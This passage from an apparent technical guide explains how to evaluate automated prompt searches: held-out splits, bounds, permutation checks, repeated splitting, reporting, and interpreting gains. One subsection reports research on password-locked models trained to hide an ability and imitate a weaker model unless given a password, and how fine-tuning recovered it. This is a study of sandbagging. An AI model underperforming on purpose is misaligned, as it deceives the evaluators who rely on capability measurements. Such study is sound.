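*R* ≤ *r* + √((ln *k* + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*))

As in the winner's curse, the possible error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. But *k* is enormous if it counts every sequence of tokens. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used a language model to give each prompt a probability *P* before the search, so that fluent prompts count as simpler than random strings:

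*R* ≤ *r* + √((−ln *P*(*prompt*) + ln(*n*/*δ*) + 2)/(2*n* − 1))

On ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, handwritten prompts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error of 25.6%. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. This is unusually close to the test error, since bounds for neural networks often exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The bound is strictly valid only if CLIP never saw the training pictures, which Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check.

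They also gave some training pictures random labels. A neural network can memorise such labels, but the prompts found by search couldn't. As the share of random labels rose, accuracy fell on the training pictures as well as the test pictures.

### Why the bounds don't rescue a 16-item score

The close bounds depend on large amounts of data. Akinwande and colleagues also searched for prompts with just 20 pictures per category from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The prompts they found had a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, and the bound rose to 63.4%. They also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output for the same pictures. It had no training errors and a test error of 3.8%, so here the searched prompts overfitted more than the trained weights did.

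Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to obtain useful bounds from 150 to 300 examples when using Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech. They gave the language model that supplied the probabilities a description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. They also had the search minimise the bound instead of the training error. The search produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that even 46.8% may be too high to be useful.

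The results somewhat support the preference for simple, fluent prompts. Searching for accuracy alone produced a much longer question, which had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%). The difference in test error could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap.

Prompt length also limits how far such theory applies to recent searches. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that results on the examples carry over to new data when the examples greatly outnumber the tokens in the prompt, and shows that they may not when the prompt is longer. In Hu and Tang's strong-start experiments, GEPA began with prompts of 755 and 2,151 words and used as few as 16 examples to choose among revisions. The reported gain was 25.0 points on each task, but the actual gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

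With only 16 examples, the formulas guarantee little. Under the first formula, at 95% confidence, the true error could be up to 31 points above the measured error for a single prompt fixed in advance, and up to 45 points above it for the best of thirty such prompts. The second formula also covers prompts generated during a search. Even for "Is this hate speech?", to which the language model gave an unusually high probability, the gap could be as large as 90 points, so a perfect score on 16 questions would guarantee a true accuracy of only 10%. With 256 examples, that limit falls to 23 points. These are worst cases, and the actual inflation in the pre-registered runs was far smaller, at 13 to 20 points with 16 examples and 1 to 5 with 256.

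## A procedure from data split to reported result

The formulas guarantee little about a prompt chosen on 16 questions, so an evaluator has to measure its accuracy on questions the search never used. This works only if the evaluator sets those questions aside before the search begins and does not use them until it ends. A reader can use the steps below to run a search or to check someone else's.

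### Official guidance

The most relevant official guidance is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests of what models can do.

Evaluators may revise prompts by hand or have a language model do it, which covers searches such as OPRO and GEPA. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also make all such changes on data that they don't use for the reported result. The Network describes failing to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets that share no questions:

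- **An exploratory set** of about 2 to 5 questions, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers.
- **A tuning set**, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings. This is the selection set.
- **An evaluation set**, typically 20% to 30%, for the final result only. This is the held-out set, and evaluators shouldn't look at it during tuning.

The Network built on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that calls elicitation "performance optimisation". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, for voluntary use, and invited comments until the end of March. The Network's guidance still cites it as an initial public draft. Three of its principles guide the choice of a test procedure: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real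 use, and costs should be controlled.

The three-way split comes from AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist it wrote for its own researchers and then published. The checklist also covers choosing a suitable baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of the tuning. For tests of agents, the Network refers evaluators to an example protocol by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

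The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more general. According to the Network, its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a prompt search, internal validity means the measured gain comes from the prompt and not from luck or leaked answers. External validity means the gain carries over to real use. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the test, which requires the exact prompt and settings.

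### Step 1: Decide what the result will describe

The evaluator first decides whether to measure one model's best performance or to compare several models. To measure one model's best performance, the evaluator searches for the best prompt the budget allows, even if it would suit no other model. A comparison needs a rule that treats all the models alike, and there are two reasonable rules.

One way to compare models is to give them all the same prompt. The result shows how well each model works with that prompt, which is useful to a company that wants to switch models without rewriting its prompts. But it can be misleading about the models' abilities. On the contract clauses, for example, the shared few-shot prompt made GPT-5.4 look far weaker than it was.

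The other option is to give every model its own search with the same seed prompts, selection questions, number of candidates and number of scored answers. Setting an equal budget in tokens or dollars is less even, because a model that reasons at length uses more of it on each answer and can test fewer prompts. The choice of proposer also affects the comparison. If each model writes its own prompts, the result depends partly on how well it writes them, but if one strong model writes them all, it may supply knowledge that the weaker models lack.

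Either rule is acceptable if the evaluator says which one applies. Using a searched prompt for one model and a default prompt for the others would favour the first model. The Network recommends always scoring answers the same way for every model, but says that how far to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Elicitation sometimes aims to measure a model's ordinary performance rather than the upper limit of its ability. In a test of a customer-service chatbot, for example, the candidates should resemble prompts a business would use. A string of word fragments might score well, but its score wouldn't show how the chatbot will perform in practice.

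Before the search, the evaluator should write all this down, along with the budget, the data split and the main comparison. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. A written plan makes it harder to stop the search at a lucky moment or to change the main measure after seeing the results.

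### Step 2: Divide the questions

Suppose an evaluator has 300 labelled questions and expects the seed prompt and the winning prompt to disagree on 10% of them. If the true gain is small, the standard error of the measured gain on *n* held-out questions is about √(0.10/*n*). The table compares a split within the Network's suggested ranges with one that swaps the sizes of the two larger sets.

| Split | Exploratory | Selection | Held-out | Standard error of the gain | Gain equal to two standard errors |
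|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5 | 215 | 80 | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Reversed | 5 | 80 | 215 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |

A measured gain of 6 points would be less than two standard errors with the suggested split and almost three with the reversed one.

The smaller selection set makes it harder to find the best prompt, but the loss in accuracy can be small. Suppose the search tests thirty candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. By the formula for the winner's curse, the winner's true accuracy is on average 7.6 points above the candidates' mean when selection uses 215 questions, and 6.9 points above it when selection uses 80. Reversing the split therefore lowers the winner's true accuracy by 0.7 points on average and reduces the standard error of the result by 39%.

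The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With a very large collection of questions, the selection set doesn't need 70% of them. With only a few hundred questions, there is a good case for reversing the proportions when the main purpose is to measure the gain, when the expected gain is small, or when the search only chooses from a short list of finished prompts.

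The suggested proportions make more sense if the search learns from mistakes, as GEPA does, because it needs one set of questions to learn from and another to score prompts on. They also suit an evaluator who mainly wants a good prompt to use, or who expects a gain of 20 points, which would be clear even on 80 questions.

With only 100 questions, neither split is satisfactory. A held-out set of 25 gives a standard error of 6.3 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the winning prompt on 64 unused questions removes the bias on average but still leaves errors of about 6 points. The best remedy is to label more questions.

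The evaluator should assign questions to the sets at random, but keep related questions and near-duplicates in the same set. If five questions concern the same passage, a prompt tuned on two of them could contain a hint that helps with the other three. If the model saw the benchmark's answers during training, its scores may be higher on all three sets however the questions are split, but using private questions reduces that risk.

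### Step 3: Test the starting prompts and run the search

The evaluator first tries the seed on the exploratory questions and reads the answers. If the model refuses, misunderstands the output format or runs out of space before it answers, the evaluator should fix the problem before starting the search. Otherwise, some of the improvement attributed to the search may come from repairing a faulty test. The Network also suggests using these questions to check that the model performs about as well as its developer reported, because some providers serve a degraded version. Five questions can reveal only a large drop in performance.

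Next, the evaluator scores the seed, any other handwritten prompts and a bare question on the selection set. If a handwritten prompt already does as well as the search's best prompt, rewriting has added nothing. The original GPS experiment lacked this comparison.

During the search, the program should save the text of every candidate and its result on every question, because averages aren't enough for the later checks. It should also keep the results of abandoned runs. An evaluator who runs a search of 30 candidates and then restarts it four times has tried 150 candidates, and picking the best of 150 tends to inflate the winner's score more than picking the best of 30.

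The model version, provider, temperature and amount of reasoning should stay the same throughout the search. If the evaluator starts letting the model reason longer halfway through, later prompts may look better only because of the extra reasoning. The search ends when it has used the planned budget.

### Step 4: Freeze the prompt and test it once

When the search ends, the evaluator picks the prompt with the best selection score and freezes everything that could affect the result: the prompt, the model settings and the program that marks the answers. The evaluator tests the seed prompt and the winning prompt on the held-out questions only after that. Testing the top five candidates on those questions and reporting the best would turn the held-out set into a second selection set.

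Suppose the evaluator chose the reversed split. On the 80 selection questions, the seed got 48 right (60.0%) and the winner 56 (70.0%). On the 215 held-out questions, the seed got 129 right (60.0%) and the winner 142 (66.0%). Only the winner was right on 17 questions and only the seed on 4, so they disagreed on 21 of 215, or 9.8%. The gain is 13/215, or 6.0 points, and its standard error is:

√((0.098 − 0.060²)/215) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

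The 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 10.1 points. The prompt is probably better than the seed, but the 10-point gain on the selection set overstated the improvement by 4 points. With only 80 held-out questions, a similar gain of 5 questions (6.3 points) would have had an interval from about −0.5 to 13 points, so it could have been due to chance.

This standard error applies to a claim about questions of the same kind, which NIST distinguishes in its AI 800-3 report from a claim about accuracy on a fixed benchmark. If the evaluator only wants to report accuracy on these 215 questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers.

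If the evaluator finds a mistake in the marking program at this stage, they can fairly correct it and mark both prompts again, provided the report mentions the correction. But if they change the prompt after seeing the held-out results, they need to test the new prompt on new questions.

### Step 5: Estimate how much luck could have gained

The evaluator can also check whether the gain on the selection set was larger than luck alone would produce. This check is especially useful when a published search has no held-out score but includes results for each question.

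If a candidate is no better than the seed, a question that only the candidate gets right could just as easily have been one that only the seed gets right. The check simulates this by swapping the two prompts' results on randomly chosen questions. In the invented example below, +1 means only the candidate was right, −1 means only the seed was right, and 0 means they did equally well.

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Total |
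|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins with two more correct answers than the seed, an apparent gain of 25 points. The program then does the following:

1. For each question, toss a coin. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of every candidate's result on that question.
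2. Add up each candidate's results again and record the highest total.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.

For example, reversing the signs on questions 2 and 3 lowers B's total to 0 and raises C's to +2, so C becomes the winner. All the candidates' results on a question have to change sign together to preserve the similarity between candidates, which affects how much luck can raise the best score.

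Only five questions in the table contain a difference, so there are 32 possible outcomes. Across them, the highest total averages 1.125, a gain of 14 points. It is +2 or more in 15 of the 32, so luck alone would produce a gain as large as B's 47% of the time.

With 80 selection questions, 30 equally good candidates and 10% disagreement, the simulated gain would average about 5 points and reach 10 points roughly one time in 20. The 10-point gain in the earlier example is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, though luck may account for much of it.

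The simulation assumes that the program scored a fixed list of candidates on the same questions. In a genetic search or GEPA, luck affects every round, so the simulated gain is likely to be too low. The simulation also can't detect answers that the proposer copied from the selection set into the prompt. For both reasons, it can't replace a held-out score.

### Repeated splitting

With a single split, the held-out questions don't help to choose the prompt, and the selection questions don't help to measure it. Repeated splitting uses questions for both purposes, but never in the same round. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a version called SIREN. It starts after the search, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that the search didn't use:

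1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and convert the scores into weights.
3. Score every prompt on the second half and calculate the weighted average.
4. Repeat this with new random halves, ten times in all, and average the results.

If prompt *k* scores *s*ₖ on the first half, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight is:

*w*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)

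A small *τ* gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring prompt. Zhang and colleagues set *τ* to 1 in their main experiments, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only 1.11 times the weight of one that scores 30%. SIREN's estimate is then close to the unweighted average accuracy of the shortlist, which can differ from the accuracy of the highest-scoring prompt.

SIREN calculates its confidence intervals without repeating the search. It gives each question a random weight, works out how this would change the estimate, and repeats the process 2,000 times. The calculation accounts for each question's effect on the choice of prompts as well as on their measured scores. When Zhang and colleagues left out the effect on the choice of prompts, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.7% of the time in the worst case.

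#### Results on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The pools contained more than 1,000 questions, and the shortlists contained six or ten prompts. The table shows how far the best prompt's score on the pool exceeded a precise calculation of SIREN's weighted average. A verdict is correct if it agrees with that calculation on whether tuning beat the default prompt.

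| Subject and search method | Best score minus weighted average | Correct verdicts, best score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, MIPROv2 | 1.43 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, MIPROv2 | 1.01 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

In one of the reversed verdicts, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% in mathematics with the default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt, but the weighted average was 19.3%.

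The best score was therefore 1.0 to 3.1 points too high as an estimate of the weighted average. But these figures don't measure the winner's curse, because the best prompt may really be better than the shortlist's average. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method by the prompts it would actually use, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average. Using the best score led to the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases, the same number as SIREN.

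This second comparison is too favourable to the best score. It treats the observed accuracies on the pool as the true ones, so a prompt that was lucky on the pool counts as a good one. A simulation with equally good prompts and 500 questions shows the effect of luck more clearly. With 50 prompts, the best score was 4.29 points too high, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it 94.4% of the time.

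Repeated splitting also reduces random error when the evaluator picks a single winner in each round. In the comparison based on the prompts each method would use, estimates were off by an average of 1.28 points with one split and 0.56 points with ten.

Two smaller experiments used Qwen3-8B as the task model and law questions that neither the search nor SIREN had seen. SIREN's estimates were 0.23 and 0.66 points above the weighted average on the new questions, and the winning prompts scored 0.80 and 0.35 points above it. The differences are small and uncertain, but an evaluator who wants to show a model's best performance should still report the winning prompt's own held-out score. SIREN is better for claims about the whole shortlist.

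#### Repeating the whole search

Nested cross-validation shows how much the result would change if the search ran again, which SIREN doesn't. The evaluator divides the questions into five parts, runs the entire search on four of them and tests the winning prompt on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. All 300 questions in the earlier example would then contribute to the final score, although each search would use only 240.

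This takes at least five searches, and Zhang and colleagues ran 20 for a single model. The searches may also return different prompts. The final score is then the search method's average performance, so the evaluator can't report it as the accuracy of any one prompt.

### Step 6: Report the search as well as the winner

A reader can't judge the winning prompt's score without knowing how many prompts the search tested and how many questions it tested them on. The table lists what a report should state, with entries for the invented example.

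| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | the best performance of one model |
| Model and settings | exact version and provider, temperature 0, medium reasoning effort |
| Seed prompts | one, handwritten, printed in full |
| Proposer | the task model, shown only the seed prompt |
| Candidates tried | 30 in one run, with no abandoned runs |
| Calls spent | 30 to write prompts, 2,480 selection answers, 430 held-out answers |
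| Set sizes | 5 exploratory, 80 selection and 215 held-out questions, assigned at random |
| Selection scores, with standard errors | seed 60.0% (5.5), winner 70.0% (5.1) |
| Held-out scores, with standard errors | seed 60.0% (3.3), winner 66.0% (3.2) |
| Held-out gain | 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.1 |
| Final prompt | printed in full, with the template and the marking rules |

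The standard error of the winner's selection score accounts only for the choice of questions, not for the winner's curse. If the report compares models, it should also state whether they shared a prompt or a search budget. Searches that found no improvement belong in the report too. AISI's researchers record negative results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

Several signs suggest that a search has gone wrong or that its result is unreliable:

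- The report gives only the winner's score, or doesn't say how many candidates the evaluator tried.
- The gain on the selection set is no larger than the sign-flip simulation produces by luck.
- Most of the gain disappears on the held-out questions, or the winner does worse there than the seed.
- The prompt contains names, numbers or answers from the selection questions, or a growing list of rules that each apply to very few cases.
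- The seed produced many invalid answers and the winner produces few, so the gain may come mainly from a repaired output format.
- A second run with the same budget returns a prompt whose held-out score is very different.
- The evaluator tested several versions of the prompt on the held-out set before choosing which result to report.

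## What a better prompt shows about the model's ability

A prompt's score on held-out questions is a lower bound on the model's best performance. If a search finds no improvement, an untried prompt might still work better. Even a confirmed gain doesn't show whether the prompt drew out an ability the model already had, supplied knowledge it lacked, or only put the model's answers into a form that the marking program accepts.

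### What success and failure show

Giummarra and colleagues define a model's headroom on a task as:

*H* = *s*max − *s*base

Here *s*base is the score with the starting prompt and *s*max is the best score any prompt could achieve with the same model, settings and marking rules. Nobody can observe *s*max directly, but no prompt's true accuracy can exceed it, so finding a better prompt raises the lower bound on *s*max.

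The bound has to allow for the limited number of held-out questions. In the previous section's invented example, the winning prompt scored 66.0% with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above about 61%.

A failed search is much weaker evidence. Suppose a share *q* of the prompts a proposer might write would reveal the ability, and the search tests *n* prompts drawn independently from the proposer. The chance that none of them reveals it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If thirty candidates all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that *q* is below about 10%. A prompt that the proposer would never write might also still work. On HellaSwag, for example, GPS reworded the instruction and missed the much larger gain from removing it.

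The lower bound also needs a limit on what the prompt may contain, since a prompt that includes the answers would make any model look capable. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally propose that a model has an ability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. For translating single French words, a prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary isn't. Many prompts found by search fall between these cases because they mix general advice with facts about the task.

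An ability that appears with one prompt may also be unreliable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one context, and as known only if the model recalls it however the question is phrased. A prompt search can show that a model has encoded a fact, but a user who phrases the question differently may still get a wrong answer. Even the best single template misses some facts that models hold, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found by asking about each fact in several ways.

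### Models trained to hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. An evaluator without the password would see only the weaker performance. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to copy the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing.

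They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model further, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

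When no good solutions were available, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The model it had learned to imitate was too weak at mathematics.

The experiment didn't include automated prompt search. Greenblatt and colleagues also consider these models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist prompts. Still, an arbitrary password would be hard for a search to find. A search improves prompts by comparing their scores, and the scores can't guide it toward the password if a nearly correct password scores no better than none.

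Real models may hide abilities in more complex ways, or not at all. In the GPS experiment, which used an ordinary model, full fine-tuning beat prompt search by only 1.6 points on average. But an evaluator who can change the weights has good reason to try fine-tuning after a prompt search fails. The result is harder to interpret than with a locked model, which researchers know had the ability before fine-tuning, because a few hundred training examples might teach an ordinary model the ability instead of revealing it.

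### Facts recovered from a model that knows none

A prompt chosen with labelled examples can carry information from those examples. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested how much this matters using the LAMA facts, which earlier researchers had used to estimate what BERT knows. Their method, OptiPrompt, is a form of soft-prompt tuning that trains a few lists of numbers for each relation, such as "place of birth". It predicted 48.6% of the facts correctly, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's strings of word fragments.

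Getting 6.4% more of the facts right than AutoPrompt did doesn't necessarily show that BERT knows that many more, because a program can guess some answers from the training examples alone. Zhong and colleagues measured how many. The training and test facts didn't overlap, but they followed similar patterns. A program that always gave a relation's most common training answer got 17.3% right. A simple classifier that also used the words in each name got 24.6%. It got 62.0% for manufacturers, because a name like "BMW M Coupe" contains the answer, and 59.6% for membership of organisations, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

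To find out whether prompts could exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers. The resulting model contained no facts, yet OptiPrompt found prompts that led it to answer 19.9% of the questions correctly. The trained BERT answered 50.8% of the same questions correctly. When asked which continent a place is on, the random model scored 72.3% by always answering "Antarctica", the most common answer in the data.

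AutoPrompt's prompts may have contained such hints even though it scored 0% with the random model. Zhong and colleagues found that six of the prompts made the trained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions people held made BERT answer "bishop" for every person.

Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact counted as easy if the simple classifier, or a BERT model with randomised weights or word representations, could predict it after training on the examples. All other facts counted as hard. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give the share of facts that BERT knows, because BERT may also know some of the easy ones.

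| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Handwritten and back-translated | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Compared with the handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 and 8.7 points, respectively. The gains on hard facts are better evidence of knowledge in BERT, though Zhong and colleagues warn that other patterns might predict some of those facts too. The split can also be too strict, because BERT probably stored many of the easy facts. The handwritten prompts got 41.5% of them right without using any training examples.

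### How far the problem applies to readable prompts

Readable prompts can have the same fault. The handwritten prompt for positions was "[X] has the position of", followed by a blank. Jiang and colleagues' search selected a version with "a" before the blank. Adding that word raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

A short prompt chosen from a list can carry far less information from the labelled examples than trained numbers can. Choosing one of 40 candidates conveys at most log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, which is enough to favour a common answer but not to store a list of facts. By contrast, OptiPrompt's basic version trains 3,840 numbers for each relation (five vectors of 768) on 800 examples. The back-translated prompts produced the most common answer less often than AutoPrompt's or OptiPrompt's prompts did.

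This limit doesn't apply when a proposer reads the examples and writes what it learns into the prompt. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, had GPT-4 write prompts for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. One task was addition in base 8, where 5 + 6 is 13. GPT-4 received sums and their answers but not the base. It wrote a prompt telling the older model to add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both were below 50 or 22 if either was 50 or more.

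The rule works for 5 + 6 and for 75 + 7, which is 104 in base 8. It fails for 12 + 13, giving 27 instead of 25. With this prompt the model got 37% of the test questions right. When the prompt explicitly asked for base-8 addition, it got 17% right before a prompt search and 28% after. The best-scoring prompt therefore showed that the model could follow a partly correct shortcut, not that it could add in base 8.

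Held-out questions don't expose a shortcut that works equally well on them. An evaluator can look for one in other ways:

- **Compare the answers.** If the new prompt makes one label much more common than it is in the held-out set, the gain may come from guessing.
- **Train a simple classifier on the selection set.** If the gain disappears on held-out questions that the classifier gets wrong, the prompt may have supplied the pattern.
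- **Write questions on which a suspected shortcut fails.** For base 8, these would include sums with no carrying.

The problem of common answers is most serious when there are few possible answers or when one answer dominates. It matters less in open-ended mathematics, where answers vary widely, but a prompt found by search can still raise the score there without improving the model's mathematics.

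### Two optimisers on two reasoning models

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, two models that reason before they answer. They ran both models on Apple computers, using a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the prompt changes. Both searches started from a one-line instruction, and the researchers also tested a longer manual prompt.

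The held-out data were 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition math problems from MATH-500. HotpotQA's F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A MATH-500 solution counts as correct only if its final answer matches the reference.

| Task and model | One-line instruction | GEPA | SkillOpt | Manual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
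| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

GEPA raised the mathematics score by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen. Both gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Neither optimiser improved the HotpotQA score. With Qwen, GEPA returned the original instruction, so the score did not change.

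Several gains on the selection data did not carry over to held-out questions. SkillOpt raised Qwen's HotpotQA selection score by 15.6 points but lowered its held-out score by 3.2. With DeepSeek, it gained 0.8 points on the selection set and lost 6.2 on held-out questions. One cause was probably a rule to answer in complete phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The longer answers shared a smaller proportion of their words with the reference. DeepSeek's mathematics skill gained 6.0 points on the selection set but only 0.4 on held-out problems. It contained facts from particular training problems, such as a rule about distances in an octahedron, and such facts seldom help with other problems.

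In a pilot on HotpotQA, the searches started from a hand-tuned prompt instead. GEPA returned it unchanged after almost ten hours, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 proposed edits over eleven hours. We would expect this if little improvement was possible, but it doesn't prove that the hand-tuned prompt was the best. In the main experiment, the manual prompt scored more than 2 points below the one-line instruction with both models.

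Each search in the main experiment ran once. The figures above come from a second complete Qwen experiment, which produced different prompts or skills from the first in three of four cases. The confidence intervals account for the choice of held-out questions but not for this variation between searches.

### Reasoning, formatting and completed requests

To explain what a gain means, Giummarra and colleagues distinguish three sources:

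| Source of the gain | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Content or reasoning | a wrong solution becomes correct | the model can solve a problem it had failed |
| Form of the answer | "106" becomes "106°" | the model had the value, but the marking program rejected its form |
| Completed requests | a request no longer times out | the server returned an answer it had failed to return before |

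Only the first kind of gain is plainly new evidence of ability. A formatting gain is still useful to an evaluator because it shows that the earlier score was too low, but it doesn't show that the model can solve anything new. A gain in completed requests may depend on the computer running the model and how busy it was.

GEPA raised DeepSeek's mathematics score mainly because more of the answers were complete and in an accepted form. Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem whose result changed. Eighteen went from being marked wrong to being marked right and four went the other way, a net gain of 14 out of 250. In six of the 18 improvements, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a form that the marking program didn't accept.

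In the other 12, the model had reached its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the answer, and average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which GEPA had corrected visibly wrong reasoning. But they couldn't inspect the reasoning behind the 12 empty answers, so the model may have solved some of those problems only with GEPA's prompt. Running the original prompt again with a higher token limit would help settle this.

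The Qwen result is better evidence of an improvement in correctness. With GEPA's prompt, Qwen solved 22 problems that it missed with the original prompt, and missed three that it solved with the original. One request timed out with each prompt, so fewer timeouts don't explain the gain. But Giummarra and colleagues don't claim that the hidden reasoning improved. GEPA's prompt for Qwen also contained many formatting rules and instructions to avoid exhaustive searches and loops, so some of the gain could come from better formatted and more complete answers.

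Giummarra and colleagues' first Qwen experiment shows how failed requests can distort a comparison between prompts. Of the 250 mathematics requests, 40 failed with the original prompt and 26 failed with GEPA's prompt. The score rose from 80.4% to 85.2%, a gain of 12 problems, but 14 more requests were completed, so the server's reliability could account for the whole gain. They tested the prompts one after another, so the difference in failures may have come from changes in the server over time. Alternating between prompts would reduce this problem.

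An evaluator can separate these sources by recording failed requests, unfinished answers and formatting errors as well as the total score. Regrading both prompts' answers with a program that accepts more formats shows how much of the gain came from formatting. The gain that remains after these checks is the relevant one for measuring mathematical ability.

### Moving a prompt to another model

If a prompt supplied general guidance about a task, it should help other models too. In 2023, Ye and colleagues took prompts for school mathematics developed on text-davinci-003 and PaLM 2-L and tested them on four other models. They found no consistent pattern. The searched prompts generally beat "Let's think step by step" on two small open models, but they all did worse than that phrase on a version of GPT-3.5. Ye and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen the phrase during training.

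More recent results are also mixed. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually helped, but less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse than the starting prompts. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to separate overlapping conversations, some systems of prompts that improved Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the seed on Gemma-4-12B.

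*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among eleven models on the hardest part of ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. The prompts changed fewer than 10% of the models' answers, so the choice among these prompts usually didn't affect whether a model answered correctly.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran six search methods on eight models and tested the resulting prompts on 559 chess puzzles. It then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the other models. Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

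How much a prompt improved the model it was developed for didn't predict how well it would work on other models. The prompt with the largest gain, developed for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. A prompt developed for Jev 1.13, a weak model that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. With that prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, compared with 14.5% with the original instruction and 16.3% with the best prompt found by searching on DeepSeek itself. The searches on DeepSeek therefore missed a better prompt, although the difference is only about seven puzzles.

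### When transfer works well

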